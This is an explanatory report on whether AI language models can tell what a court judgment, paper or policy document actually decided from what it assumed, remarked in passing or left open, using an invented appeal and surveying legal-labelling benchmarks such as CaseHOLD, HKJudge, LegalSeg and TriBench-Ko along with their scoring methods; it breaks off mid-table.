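# Whether AI systems can tell what a source decided from what it left open

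## What it means for a source to decide a question or leave it open

Court judgments, scientific papers and policy documents mix statements that settle a question with statements that don't. On one page, a judge may repeat a litigant's argument, assume one point, rule on another and say that a third remains undecided. A research paper states a hypothesis, reports a measurement and lists what the measurement cannot show. Lawyers and scientists spend years learning to tell these statements apart, because they often look alike but have very different consequences.

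Many people now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to label passages, write summaries and answer questions about judgments, papers, statutes and reports. The text that a model receives or cites is its *source*. Researchers in law and computer science have been testing whether the models' output preserves each statement's status or presents arguments as rulings and open questions as settled. These tests draw on older work by legal theorists, who have argued for more than a century about which parts of a judgment bind later courts, and by linguists, who have developed methods for recording who in a text believes what.

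### An invented appeal

Ms Reyes stored a piano with a company called Harbour Storage, and a burst pipe ruined it. Her contract allows a claim only if she gives "written notice" of the damage within fourteen days. She sent an email, Harbour refused to pay, the trial judge sided with Harbour, and she appealed. The appeal judgment runs to six sentences:

1. Ms Reyes argues that her email was written notice from the moment she sent it.
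2. The trial judge found that nobody at Harbour opened the email until the fourteen days had passed.
3. We assume, without deciding, that a fourteen-day limit is fair to consumers.
4. An email counts as written notice if the recipient opens it within the time limit, and not otherwise, so we dismiss the appeal.
5. A letter counts as soon as it arrives, whether or not anyone opens it.
6. We leave for another case the question whether a text message can be written notice.

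Sentence 1 reports a *party claim*, which is an assertion by a litigant, a witness or some other quoted person that the source repeats without adopting. Sentence 2 reports a *finding*, which is a conclusion the source itself reaches, as a court does on the facts or a study does from its data. The trial judge made this finding, and the appeal court repeats it and builds on it.

Sentence 3 is an *assumption for the sake of argument*. The court treats the time limit as fair only to reach the point about email. The American law professors Abramowicz and Stearns (2005) explain in *Defining Dicta* that courts generally argue this way to show that the outcome does not depend on the assumed point. A reader therefore cannot infer from the result that the court thought the limit was fair.

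Sentence 4 contains the *holding*, which is the court's decision on a point of law that it needed for its judgment, and which can bind later courts. Sentence 5 is a *dictum* (plural *dicta*), a statement of law that binds nobody and that the court did not need for its decision, because the case involved no letter. Sentence 6 sets out a *reserved question*, one that the court says it is not deciding.

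People may keep citing a dictum as law long after the case is decided, as they do with the line about shouting fire in a theatre, probably the best-known American dictum. Resch, in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Holdings and Dicta*, traces the line to a 1919 Supreme Court case about leaflets against the military draft. Justice Holmes used the theatre as an analogy, and the Court would have ruled the same way without it.

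Now suppose that someone asks for the judgment in one sentence and gets this:

> The appeal court found that Harbour opened the email too late. It ruled that the fourteen-day limit is fair, that emails and text messages count only if someone opens them in time, and that a letter counts even if no one opens it.

Every topic in the summary comes from the judgment, and the part about email is right. But the summary presents the fairness of the limit as a ruling when the court only assumed it, presents the question of text messages as decided when the court reserved it, and presents a remark about letters as law. It also attributes the trial judge's finding to the appeal court, which is a smaller error. A customer who reads this summary will not bother to challenge the time limit, although no court has ruled on whether it is fair. An accurate sentence could be just as short: "The court dismissed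 the appeal because nobody opened the email in time, assumed without deciding that the limit was fair, and left text messages for another case."

### The same distinctions in science and policy

Scientific papers make similar distinctions. Imagine a trial of a sleeping pill. The *hypothesis*, which the trial is meant to test, is that the pill lengthens sleep. A reader who quotes it as the outcome makes the same mistake as one who quotes Ms Reyes's argument as the ruling. The *result*, the counterpart of a finding, is that patients who took the pill slept twenty minutes longer than those who took a placebo. A *limitation* is a boundary on what the study can show. If nobody over 65 took part, for example, doctors can learn little from the trial about older patients. The evidence on some point may also be *inconclusive*. If too few patients fell over for anyone to say whether the pill causes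 falls, the summary "the pill does not cause falls" wrongly presents an open question as settled.

Courts must also deal with inconclusive evidence. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, stress that a judge has a duty to deliver a judgment, and that when the evidence is inconclusive, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. If Ms Reyes could not prove that the pipe ruined her piano, she would lose, but the judgment would not be a finding that the pipe did no harm.

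In policy documents, the firmest statement is usually a *commitment* ("the government will close its last coal plant by 2032"). An *aim* ("the government aims to double rail travel") is weaker. Negotiators also accept vague phrases, such as "appropriate measures", because each side can read them in its own way. This is *deliberate ambiguity*, wording that drafters purposely leave open to more than one reading. It is common in statutes. Linna and Linna describe "general clauses", in which legislators use words such as "reasonable" or "fair" to give courts discretion, as one of several uses drafters have for vagueness. Unlike an explicitly reserved question, a vague phrase isn't marked as open, so a reader who gives it one definite meaning may never notice that they have settled something the drafters chose not to decide.

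### Why lawyers disagree about what a court held

Real judgments are harder to label than the invented appeal because they are much longer and judges rarely mark which sentence is the holding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a typical judgment in common-law countries such as England and the United States: the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question and the outcome for the parties. Lawyers call the binding ruling the *ratio decidendi*, and the entry says that readers construct it from the judgment. Even when a court states the *ratio* itself, the exact wording does not bind later courts.

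Much of the difficulty in saying what a case decided is choosing how generally to state the ruling. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could cover drinks, anything people consume, any article for human use, or anything that can injure if made carelessly, and the facts fit all four. Leggatt, a UK Supreme Court judge, has said that a fundamental question for the legal system is how precedents can bind at all, given that the facts of every case are different.

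Even US Supreme Court justices can disagree about what an earlier case decided. In *Andrew v. White*, in January 2025, the Court ruled that a federal appeals court had misread the holding of a 1991 decision. Resch recounts that the two dissenting justices thought the appeals court had read the decision correctly and the majority had misread it.

The most common definition of a holding is based on necessity. According to the Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise*, the US Supreme Court in 2001 treated a case's outcome and the earlier determinations "necessary" to it as the holding. Eugene Wambaugh, an American legal scholar, had published a test for this by 1894. The reader inserts a word that reverses a proposition's meaning, then asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the proposition is a dictum.

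The necessity test is easy to apply, but it fails when a court gives two independent reasons for its decision. Suppose a court strikes down a law because it violates both equal protection and due process. Either reason would be enough alone, so neither is necessary, and under the test the case has no holding. Judge Alex Kozinski raised this objection against a colleague in *United States v. Johnson* (2001), a case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Abramowicz and Stearns add that a court can nearly always find a narrower ground for the same outcome, so a strict necessity test would reduce almost any broad ruling to dictum, and courts do not treat broad rulings that way.

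Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that a judge makes law by choosing which facts are material, and that the holding is the proposition that the result follows from those facts. He presumed that details of person, time, place, kind and amount are immaterial and that other facts are material, unless the judge indicates otherwise. Julius Stone objected that a reader can describe the same fact at many levels of generality. A.W.B. Simpson objected that facts become material only through the legal principle the judge applies, so a reader must find the principle before identifying the material facts. Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation so far but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous in it.

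Abramowicz and Stearns picture a court's reasoning as a path from the facts to the judgment. A statement on the path the court chose is a holding if the court actually decided it, if it rests on the facts of the case, and if it leads to the judgment. Everything else is dicta. A statement can be a holding even if the court could have taken a shorter or narrower path, and even if that step points away from the final result. They compare such a step to a turn south that a traveller has to make on the way north.

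According to the first half of sentence 4, an email counts as written notice if the recipient opens it within the time limit. Goodhart's rule is that when a judge holds that some fact defeats a claim, the further remark that the claim would have succeeded without that fact is a dictum. Ms Reyes lost because nobody opened her email in time, so the court's remark about emails that are opened in time is a dictum. Wambaugh's test gives the same result, because a court that thought emails never count would also have dismissed her appeal.

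Under Abramowicz and Stearns's definition, by contrast, the first half of sentence 4 is part of the holding. The court stated a two-way rule ("if the recipient opens it within the time limit, and not otherwise"), which they call a biconditional. Because the "not otherwise" half leads to the judgment, they count the whole rule as leading to it, though they allow some room for debate.

The choice of definition affects the next customer. Suppose Harbour opens Mr Lind's email on day three and then argues that only paper is written notice. A lower court must reject that argument under Abramowicz and Stearns's definition but may consider it under Goodhart's.

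Whether a statement counts as holding or dictum can depend on the court. Tyler reports in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* that most American courts ask whether the statement was necessary to the outcome, while several state courts and one federal appeals court treat any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as holding. The choice of definition seems to matter in practice. Tyler found that after the Ninth Circuit adopted the broader definition, it was more likely to follow its own precedent when the parties disputed which statements were holding.

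### What this means for an answer key

A researcher might turn the judgment into a test question by asking whether the court held that an email opened in time is written notice. One lawyer might put "yes" in the answer key and another "no", both with good authority. Whether a model that answers "no" is marked right then depends on who wrote the key, so its score on such questions measures agreement with a convention about what counts as a holding as much as reading skill. A test of this kind should state which definition of a holding its labels use. It also helps to know how often lawyers agree when they label the same passages independently.

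Other items are much safer, because courts have more power to disclaim a holding than to create one. Judge Pierre Leval opened a lecture on dicta by quoting an earlier judge, Henry Friendly, who said that a judge "cannot transmute dictum into decision by waving a wand" and saying "hold". Abramowicz and Stearns likewise think that the label "we hold" cannot make a statement a holding if it fails their conditions, except perhaps in the US Supreme Court. A passage in the *Johnson* case, which the company Alexi reproduces, shows a disclaimer taking effect. It cites three earlier decisions in which judges had refrained from announcing a standard for the use of deadly force, and concludes that their remarks on the subject could not settle it.

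Sentences 1, 3 and 6 of the invented judgment are therefore fair test items under all of these definitions. "We assume, without deciding" is not a ruling under any theory of precedent, so a model that reports a ruling on text messages has made a mistake, whichever theory is right.

A court may decide a claim on its merits without mentioning whether the claimant had *standing*, the legal right to bring it. Abramowicz and Stearns think the court has not then decided that she had standing, though they call the issue close. An answer key therefore needs a label for points the source doesn't mention, in addition to "decided" and "reserved".

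### How linguists record who stands behind a claim

Linguists study who in a text commits to a claim, and how firmly. One of the main collections for this work is *FactBank 1.0* (Sauri and Pustejovsky, 2009), which labels the events in 208 newswire and broadcast news documents.

*FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) explains that each label has two parts. The first gives the degree of certainty: CT for certain, PR for probable, PS for possible, and U for unknown or uncommitted. The second gives the direction: plus if the event happens, minus if it does not, and a small u if that stays open. CT+ means "certainly so", and Uu means the person does not know or does not commit. Saurí calls the people and bodies who hold these views "sources", but this report calls them "speakers" to distinguish them from source texts.

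The author of a text is always one speaker, and verbs such as "say" and "believe" introduce others. A reader learns what those others think only through the author, so the speakers are nested inside one another. Saurí works through the sentence "The newspaper reported that AT&T said it would double its assets." The event is the doubling, and it needs a label for each of four views.

| Whose view of the doubling | Label | Why |
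|---|---|---|
| The author | Uu | The author passes on a report and takes no side |
| The newspaper, according to the author | Uu | The newspaper only passes on AT&T's words |
| AT&T, according to the author | Uu | The author does not vouch that AT&T said anything |
| AT&T, according to the newspaper, according to the author | CT+ | In the newspaper's report, AT&T is certain |

Only the longest chain contains a commitment. Shortening the sentence to "AT&T will double its assets" moves that commitment up two levels, from AT&T past the newspaper to the author.

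Changing a single verb can change the labels. If the newspaper "discovered" that AT&T said so, the author vouches that AT&T said it, and the third row becomes CT+. If the sentence reads "AT&T knew it would double its assets", the author also vouches for the doubling, because people can only know things that are true.

The scheme captures part of what matters in the invented judgment. It labels sentence 1 CT+ for Ms Reyes and Uu for the court, which is correct for a party's claim. But Saurí told annotators to use only the sentence in front of them and to treat all speakers as equally reliable, so the court's label would stay at Uu even though the court rejects her argument three sentences later. The scheme also doesn't record authority. The court is as certain about letters in sentence 5 as about the email in sentence 4, and the certainty labels don't show that only one of these statements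 binds later courts.

FactBank is more useful on *hedges*, the words and phrases that limit how firmly someone makes a claim. "May", "might" and "perhaps" point to PS (possible), and "probably" and "likely" to PR (probable). When the wording leaves doubt, annotators test whether a continuation makes sense. "It may not change for a couple of years, but it most probably will" makes sense, so "may not" expresses mere possibility. "I think it's not going to change, but it probably will" sounds wrong, so "I think" expresses more than possibility. Looking for hedge words alone is not enough, because the same word can mean different things. In Saurí's examples, a surgeon who "could finally see the tumor" did see it (CT+), foreigners who "could become hostages" possibly will (PS+), and a president who "could call" up reservists had the power to, which leaves open whether any president used it (Uu).

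Promised and ordered events also get the label Uu. "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" is equally consistent with the Soviets leaving the next day and with their staying. Readers of policy texts often miss this difference between a definite commitment and an event that remains open. "The government has promised to close the plant" reports a definite commitment, but it does not establish that the plant will close.

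Nested beliefs, the rows below the first in the table above, seem to be the hard part for AI systems. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) tested several language models on FactBank without worked examples. Its best method set a new record on FactBank, but the models did particularly badly on nested beliefs. These were early-2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### Recognising, preserving and volunteering

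Another Harbour customer wants to report damage by text message. She gives a chatbot the judgment and could ask it three things.

She could ask, "Did the court decide whether a text message is written notice?" Answering requires *recognising* a claim's status when asked. This is the easiest of her questions to get right, because the wording raises the possibility that the court did not decide.

If she asks for a summary, the model has to preserve the status of each statement while changing the words, though nobody has told it that status matters. The typical failure is *certainty inflation*, which means stating a claim more firmly than the source does, as when "we assume" becomes "the court ruled". Researchers who study summaries call one *faithful* if the source supports everything in it. That is not quite enough for this customer, because a summary that left out sentence 6 could still be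 faithful without telling her that text messages are an open question.

Or she could ask what she wants to know: "Can I give Harbour notice by text?" She expects a yes or a no, but to answer well, the model has to volunteer that the court left the point open and tell her that a letter or a promptly opened email would be safer.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A model can label a question open when asked directly, yet answer it in conversation as if it were settled. The *reporting gap* is the share of questions that a model labels open when asked directly, minus the share that it plainly describes as open in an ordinary answer. If it labels 80 of 100 questions open when asked but describes only 50 that way in ordinary answers, the gap is 30 percentage points. Conversely, a model might copy "left for another case" into a summary and then mislabel the same sentence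 in a quiz.

*Abstention* means declining to pick an answer, or saying that the source does not settle the question. Testers can check for it with a multiple-choice item in which every option is wrong, such as one that asks whether a court held that text messages count or that they do not, when the court decided neither. The *wrong-pick rate* is the share of such items on which a model picks an option anyway. A model that always abstained would have a wrong-pick rate of zero but be useless, so a fair test must also include questions that the source settles.

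*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A model that gives 80 percent confidence on each of a hundred questions, and gets about 80 of them right, is well calibrated. Confidence in an answer is different from the openness of the question, so a careful reader can be 99 percent sure that the court left text messages undecided. A reply of "probably yes, 60 percent" may be a decent forecast of some future ruling, but the customer learns nothing from it about what this court did. Linna and Linna describe language models as poorly calibrated and often overconfident. They see a particular danger in the courtroom, where somebody has to notice that the evidence does not settle the matter before a judge can apply the burden of proof.

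## Labelling tests on court judgments

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises a statement's status is to show it a passage from a judgment and ask for a label. Researchers have used multiple-choice questions, labels for every sentence of a judgment, and true-or-false statements about a case. The scores need careful interpretation, because a model that never notices an open question can still score very well.

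### How to score a labeller

In a hypothetical test of 100 sentences from judgments, the court decides something in 95 and reserves a question in the other 5. Model A labels all 100 "decided". Model B correctly labels 3 of the 5 reserved questions, but it also labels 4 of the decided sentences "reserved".

*Accuracy* is the share of labels that are right. Model A gets 95 percent and Model B gets 94, so Model A scores higher even though it missed every open question.

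*F1* scores one label at a time. It is twice the number of sentences the model correctly gave the label, divided by the number it gave the label plus the number that should have had it. Five sentences should have been labelled "reserved". Model B gave seven sentences that label, three of them correctly, so its F1 for "reserved" is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5. Model A's is zero. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

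*Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. Two people who label nearly everything "decided" will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the text. Kappa is the rate at which they agree minus the rate expected by luck, given how often each uses each label, divided by the largest possible gap, which is 100 percent minus the rate expected by luck. Model A would match the answer key 95 percent of the time by luck, and it matches 95 percent of the time, so its kappa is zero. Model B would match 88.7 percent of the time by luck, and it matches 94 percent of the time, so its kappa is 5.3 divided by 11.3, or 0.47.

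| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (never says "reserved") | 95% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Model B (finds three of five) | 94% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Researchers mostly use kappa to compare two human labellers, and accuracy or macro-F1 to compare a model with an answer key.

### CaseHOLD and what it measures

American judges often follow a citation with a bracketed note on what the cited case held, such as "(holding that consideration exists where a customer must visit the store)". In 2021 Lucia Zheng and colleagues turned these notes into a test called CaseHOLD. As Demir (2026) describes in *Commit or Abstain?*, the model receives a short excerpt from the citing judgment, with a gap in place of the note, and five candidate holdings. One is the judge's own note, and the other four are notes from other citations that the builders chose for their similar wording.

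Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, gives an easy example. The excerpt is about the Coast Guard's power to stop and search American vessels, and the gap follows a citation to a 1986 case. All five options concern searches, seizures or the Fourth Amendment, but only one mentions the high seas. The topics of the others include a forfeiture statute and strip searches of prison inmates. All eight models that Arvin tested chose the right option, and many people with no legal knowledge would too.

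The test only requires a model to reject holdings that belong to other cases. As *MExAS* (2026) points out, the wrong options are the right answers to other items, so a model never has to reject a statement because it is a dictum. The test's name suggests that it measures whether a model can separate holdings from dicta, and some researchers have described it that way. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), for example, lists "distinguishing holdings from dicta" among the things the task requires.

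A model also could not check whether the right answer is a holding. It is given the judgment that makes the citation and not the judgment cited, so it has little or no information about the facts and outcome of the earlier case, which Wambaugh's test, Goodhart's, and Abramowicz and Stearns's all require. The answer key relies on the later judge's description. If a judge who had skimmed the invented appeal wrote "*Reyes v. Harbour Storage* (holding that a letter counts as soon as it arrives)", CaseHOLD would count the dictum about letters as the correct holding and mark a model wrong for rejecting it.

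A high score shows that a model can follow a legal argument well enough to tell which proposition the judge needed at that point. Lawyers use this skill when they check a citation, but it is different from telling what a court decided.

### Scores and memory

Arvin ran eight models on all 5,314 test items without any special training. Larger models did better within each family, and the best, GPT-4o, reached a macro-F1 of 0.744. This is within the range of about 0.71 to 0.77 published for the best models trained specially for legal text. When all eight models chose the same option, they were right 92 percent of the time, but their average accuracy fell to 40 percent when they split three ways.

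The scores have since risen a good deal. In October 2026 Demir reported 88.2 percent accuracy for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 88.1 percent for Perplexity's pplx-decider, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. (Demir found macro-F1 and accuracy nearly identical on this test, so the figures are comparable with Arvin's.) But Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna got 75 and 78 percent, about as good as a small legal model from 2021 that Demir trained on CaseHOLD's own examples. All of these are cheap models, and the ones that write text ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so current AI can probably score above 88 percent. The highest possible score may be somewhat below 100 percent. *MExAS* counted 573 passages, about one percent of the full set of 53,137, that have no gap for a holding.

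The judgments behind CaseHOLD are public, so models were very likely trained on many of them. To test whether GPT-4o was remembering cases or using the excerpt, Arvin had a second model replace the case names and citations in each excerpt with invented ones. This changed about a tenth of the text but not the legal argument. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88 percent of its answers stayed the same.

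Demir repeated the experiment on 406 items with ten newer models, which lost between 0.5 and 5.7 points. But Demir also tried the reverse, showing the models only the citation and the five options. Guessing would score 20 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4 percent, and even GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, scored 34.7 percent.

The strongest models have memorized a great deal of case law, and they can also work out the answer from the excerpt with the names hidden. On CaseHOLD, memory and reading nearly always give the same answer. They give different answers when a judge cites a famous case for a minor point, or when the excerpt differs from the version the model memorized, and CaseHOLD's scores don't show which one a model would then rely on. Demir also tested the models with the right holding missing from the list, and every model did worse.

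### Whether a holding still stands

A model can match a holding to its citation even if it cannot tell that a later court has overruled the case. In Arvin's Coast Guard excerpt, the citation continues after the gap with the words "superseded by statute on other grounds". All eight models filled the gap correctly, but the test did not cover what the statute had changed or whether the holding still stood.

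Demir acknowledges this limit. The experiment removes the right holding from the list, but it doesn't test precedents that a later court has overruled, which is another way for authority to be missing. In earlier work on classifying how later courts treat a precedent, Demir concluded that some mistakes matter far more than others. A lawyer who relies on an overruled case may lose because of it, whereas confusing two degrees of approval will rarely hurt anyone.

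Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a related test from the publisher Thomson Reuters. It has 308 pairs of passages, each pairing a passage from a judgment with a passage that it cites. The model has to classify the cited passage as directly supporting, indirectly supporting or contradicting the other one. The correct answers come from the signal words that American judges put before citations, such as "see" for support and "contra" for contradiction. GPT-4 scored a macro-F1 of 0.41, compared with about 0.3 for guessing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are far stronger on legal tasks generally, so the score is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what AI can do today. The test also covers only disagreement that the citing judge flagged, so it misses the way a precedent can lose its force years later, in a judgment that neither passage mentions.

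### Labelling every sentence

Tests that label whole judgments come closer to what a reader of the Harbour Storage appeal has to do. The largest recent effort for Hong Kong is *HKJudge* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for which ten graduate students of legal linguistics labelled every sentence of 4,000 criminal judgments, about 290,000 sentences. The judgments date from 1968 to 2024 and come in equal numbers from five levels of court. The students trained until their labels matched more than 80 percent of a set of model answers. A tenth of the sentences went to more than one student, and agreement on these, measured by kappa, was 0.8, which is high for a scheme with so many labels.

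Of the 26 labels, fifteen cover facts and other material that the court reports, eight cover the court's own reasoning, two cover the result, and one covers everything else, such as "Court adjourns". Sixty percent of the labels applied in the corpus belong to the fact group, 28 percent to reasoning and under 4 percent to results.

Some of these labels capture distinctions that matter in the invented appeal. The fact group has one label for a party's argument and another for an assertion by a defendant or a lawyer "which may or may not be factual". A judge's assertion goes in the reasoning group. Another label marks anything an appeal court repeats from the court below, so a model that used it correctly would not attribute the trial judge's finding to the appeal court.

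Xuan and colleagues tested models *zero-shot* (without training on the task) and retested some after *fine-tuning* (further training on labelled examples). The table shows accuracy and macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Macro-F1, zero-shot | Macro-F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.2 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | – | 72.4 | – |
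| GPT-4 | 73.5 | – | 70.9 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.0 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 64.5 | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| ML-LJP (small legal model) | – | 64.9 | – | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by more than five points but its macro-F1 by only 1.4, which is within the margin of error. The larger Qwen model shows the same pattern. Apparently both models improved mostly on the common labels, which is discouraging for identifying reserved questions, since these are rare in any judgment.

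Xuan and colleagues conclude that all the models fall noticeably short of the human experts. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because they report a kappa for the people and accuracy for the models. If two annotators would agree on 10 to 20 percent of sentences by chance, a kappa of 0.8 means they agreed on 82 to 84 percent. Claude Opus 4 would then be about five to seven points behind. Both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so newer models may well have closed the gap.

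Which mistakes the models make matters more. Xuan and colleagues write that the line between the fact labels and the reasoning labels "tends to rest on whose voice is speaking", because a party's argument and a judge's reasoning can use the same words. One of their examples is a sentence saying that a court does not pick a purpose it likes and then read the statute to fit. They label it as the judge's reasoning from case law, but a barrister could have said the same thing. A model that gets this wrong credits the court with a litigant's words. A model that confuses the main event with background detail does not, yet both errors count equally in the table, and Xuan and colleagues don't count how often each one happened.

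The human annotators had the most trouble telling admissions from assertions. In one case a lawyer "accepted" that the defendant had caused a man to lose his property but added that the defendant kept none of it. Whether this was an admission depends on whether the lawyer had authority to bind the defendant, which a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

### Whose argument was it?

In *LegalSeg* (Nigam, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), law students labelled 7,120 judgments of India's Supreme Court and High Courts, containing nearly 1.5 million sentences. They used only seven labels: facts, issue, arguments of the petitioner, arguments of the respondent, reasoning, decision and none. The models tested often confused facts with reasoning, and one side's arguments with the other's.

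The sample sentences show why the petitioner's arguments are hard to tell from the respondent's. One begins "According to him" and gives the petitioner's reading of a tax provision. Another begins "He submitted that" and gives the respondent's. A lawyer who saw either sentence alone would have to guess who "he" was. Context helped a language model trained on Indian law, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.49 when given one sentence at a time and 0.58 when also given the two sentences before it.

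An older kind of neural network, which reads the sentences in order and learns which label tends to follow which, had the best macro-F1, 0.77. This figure deserves some caution because the same network's accuracy was only 0.62. Macro-F1 normally exceeds accuracy when a model does better on rare labels than on common ones, but Nigam and colleagues report that their models overused the common labels at the expense of rare ones, which should make macro-F1 lower than accuracy.

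Another of their models, a real-life model similar to Model A, labelled half the sentences correctly and had a macro-F1 of 0.14. Their fine-tuned chatbot-style model had a lower macro-F1, 0.09, but it was a version of Llama 2 from 2023, far weaker than the models people use now.

Neither corpus's labels would separate all six sentences of the invented appeal. The labels below best fit the two sets of definitions.

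| Sentence | Status | HKJudge label | LegalSeg label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ms Reyes's argument about sending | Party claim | Argument | Arguments of petitioner |
| 2. Nobody opened the email in time | Trial judge's finding | Information from the court below | Facts |
| 3. The time limit is fair | Assumption | Other reasoning | Reasoning |
| 4. The email rule, and the dismissal | Holding and outcome | Result | Decision |
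| 5. Letters count on arrival | Dictum | Other reasoning | Reasoning |
| 6. Text messages | Reserved question | Other reasoning | Reasoning |

An assumption, a dictum and a reserved question all get the same label. The holding gets a different one only because sentence 4 also dismisses the appeal. If the court had stated its rule about emails in one sentence and dismissed the appeal in the next, the rule would also be labelled as reasoning, like the remark about letters. A model could score 100 percent on either corpus and still be unable to tell a customer which of these points the court decided. Both corpora can test whether a model distinguishes the parties' claims from the court's views.

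LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks, includes a similar exercise with whole paragraphs. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a model sorts 367 paragraphs from US federal appeals courts into facts, procedural history, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and decree. The procedural history label covers the lower court's ruling, which has no label of its own in LegalSeg. In one LegalSeg example, a sentence about the High Court's refusal to interfere is labelled "issue". But the LegalBench exercise has no label for a party's argument, and a paragraph that states a rule gets the same label whether or not the decision depended on it.

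Chen and colleagues compared ten models, which scored between 77 and 84 percent on LegalBench as a whole. That average covers so many contract clauses and so much other material that it is almost no guide to how well the models do this one task.

### True or false statements about a judgment

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on Korean cases with 1,414 true-or-false items. Depending on the task, the model reads a judgment, a complaint or a statement of facts, then says whether a prepared statement about it is correct. This might be a summary of the judgment or a list of relevant precedents. Each false statement contains a planted error of a known type. Three Korean attorneys checked the answers, and the test leaves out items on which they and the original annotator could not agree.

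The best model, GPT-5.4, had an overall macro-F1 of 0.835. It scored 0.933 at rejecting statements with invented content but only 0.533 at rejecting statements that left out something legally essential. The average for omissions across all 13 models was 0.450. Random guessing on a balanced set of true and false items would score about 0.5.

The models seem to accept a summary as long as everything in it is true, even when it omits something legally decisive. In the invented appeal, that would mean approving a summary that never mentions text messages. This is arguably defensible, since an incomplete summary isn't necessarily false, and a clearer instruction might have changed the scores. The models also had to answer in at most 64 tokens (a few dozen words), which left little room for reasoning.

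Three wrong answers about one case show how a ruling's status can be misstated. South Korea's Supreme Court rejected a lower court's reasoning in a ruling on a mortgage contract, held that the contract was void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and sent the case back.

A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, wrongly accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the lower court's reasoning. It may have accepted nearly every item rather than misread this judgment in particular, since its overall macro-F1 was 0.342, and giving the same answer to every item in a balanced test yields 0.333.

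Qwen3.5-9B's result is better evidence because the model came third overall. It accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court and the evidence for the party's incapacity. GPT-4o accepted a summary that included the opinion that treating the contract as voidable (valid until someone cancels it) would be more balanced. The court had decided otherwise, so the summary mixed an outsider's opinion into a report of a ruling.

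Models also had trouble with leading questions, where the instruction favoured a position that the judgment did not support, such as a lower court's view that the higher court had rejected. GPT-5.4 scored 0.830 on these and the average model scored 0.645. A litigant who lost is likely to ask this sort of question.

### What can stand in for a test on dicta

None of the label sets described here has a tag for dicta, so evidence on whether models can recognise dicta has to come from tests of related skills.

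One candidate tests whether a model can find the material facts on which Goodhart's theory relies. Chen and colleagues describe a task with 495 items. In each, a model reads a *headnote* (a short summary of one point of law in a judgment) along with the legal question at issue, then lists up to five facts that the court relied on, leaving out background. A model that failed at this could hardly state a holding under Goodhart's theory. But the headnote already identifies the point of law, which is much of the work, and another AI model grades the answers.

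SCALR, a LegalBench task, reflects the idea that a court decides the questions put to it better than CaseHOLD does. The model reads the question that the US Supreme Court agreed to answer in a case and picks the matching holding from five. All 571 items come from cases with a single question, which avoids the problem of deciding which of several rulings counts. In CaseHOLD, nothing ties the right answer to the question before the earlier court. As in CaseHOLD, though, every option in SCALR is a holding, and a model could do well by matching topics.

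A direct test looks feasible. American judges sometimes write "(dictum)" after a citation, much as they write "(holding that ...)", and a researcher could collect those notes as Zheng and colleagues collected holdings. The test would have to include the earlier judgment, to show what the decision depended on. The answer key would record only one later judge's view of the earlier court's remark.

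## Tests in which no offered answer is right

In most of the labelling tests above, one of the options was always correct, so a model could score well by picking the closest match. When a lawyer searches for a case to cite, the right one may not be among the results, and the useful reply is then that none of them fits. Researchers can test whether a model recognises this situation by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question and adding an option such as "none of these".

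Such a test yields two error rates. The wrong-pick rate is the share of items with no correct option in which the model picks an option anyway. The *false-abstention rate* is the share of items with a correct option in which the model abstains. A model that abstains more readily will usually have a lower wrong-pick rate and a higher false-abstention rate.

### Removing the right holding

Demir ran this test with CaseHOLD, in which a model picks the holding that a judge attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, chosen at random, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Every item also got a sixth option saying that none of the listed holdings was right. The replacements resembled the missing holding about as closely as CaseHOLD's usual wrong options do, so they were not unusually tempting.

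In one item, a judge declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight, and cites a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000. All five holdings offered mention remedies, but none is the one the judge gave. The holding that replaced the correct one is about remedies that a party did not pursue in time. All six models that write text chose it.

The other four models in the study are *decision models*, a kind that appeared in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev. They are built on language models but write no text. The user gives Jev a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev reads everything in one pass and returns a probability for each answer (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, *Jev in Medicine*, 2026). TypeSafe trains it to make those probabilities match how often the answers are right. Jev cannot invent a case that isn't on the list, but it cannot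 reject the whole list unless the user includes that option. Three of the four decision models rejected the list in the item about remedies.

| Model | Output | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Probabilities | 30.1% | 26.2% |
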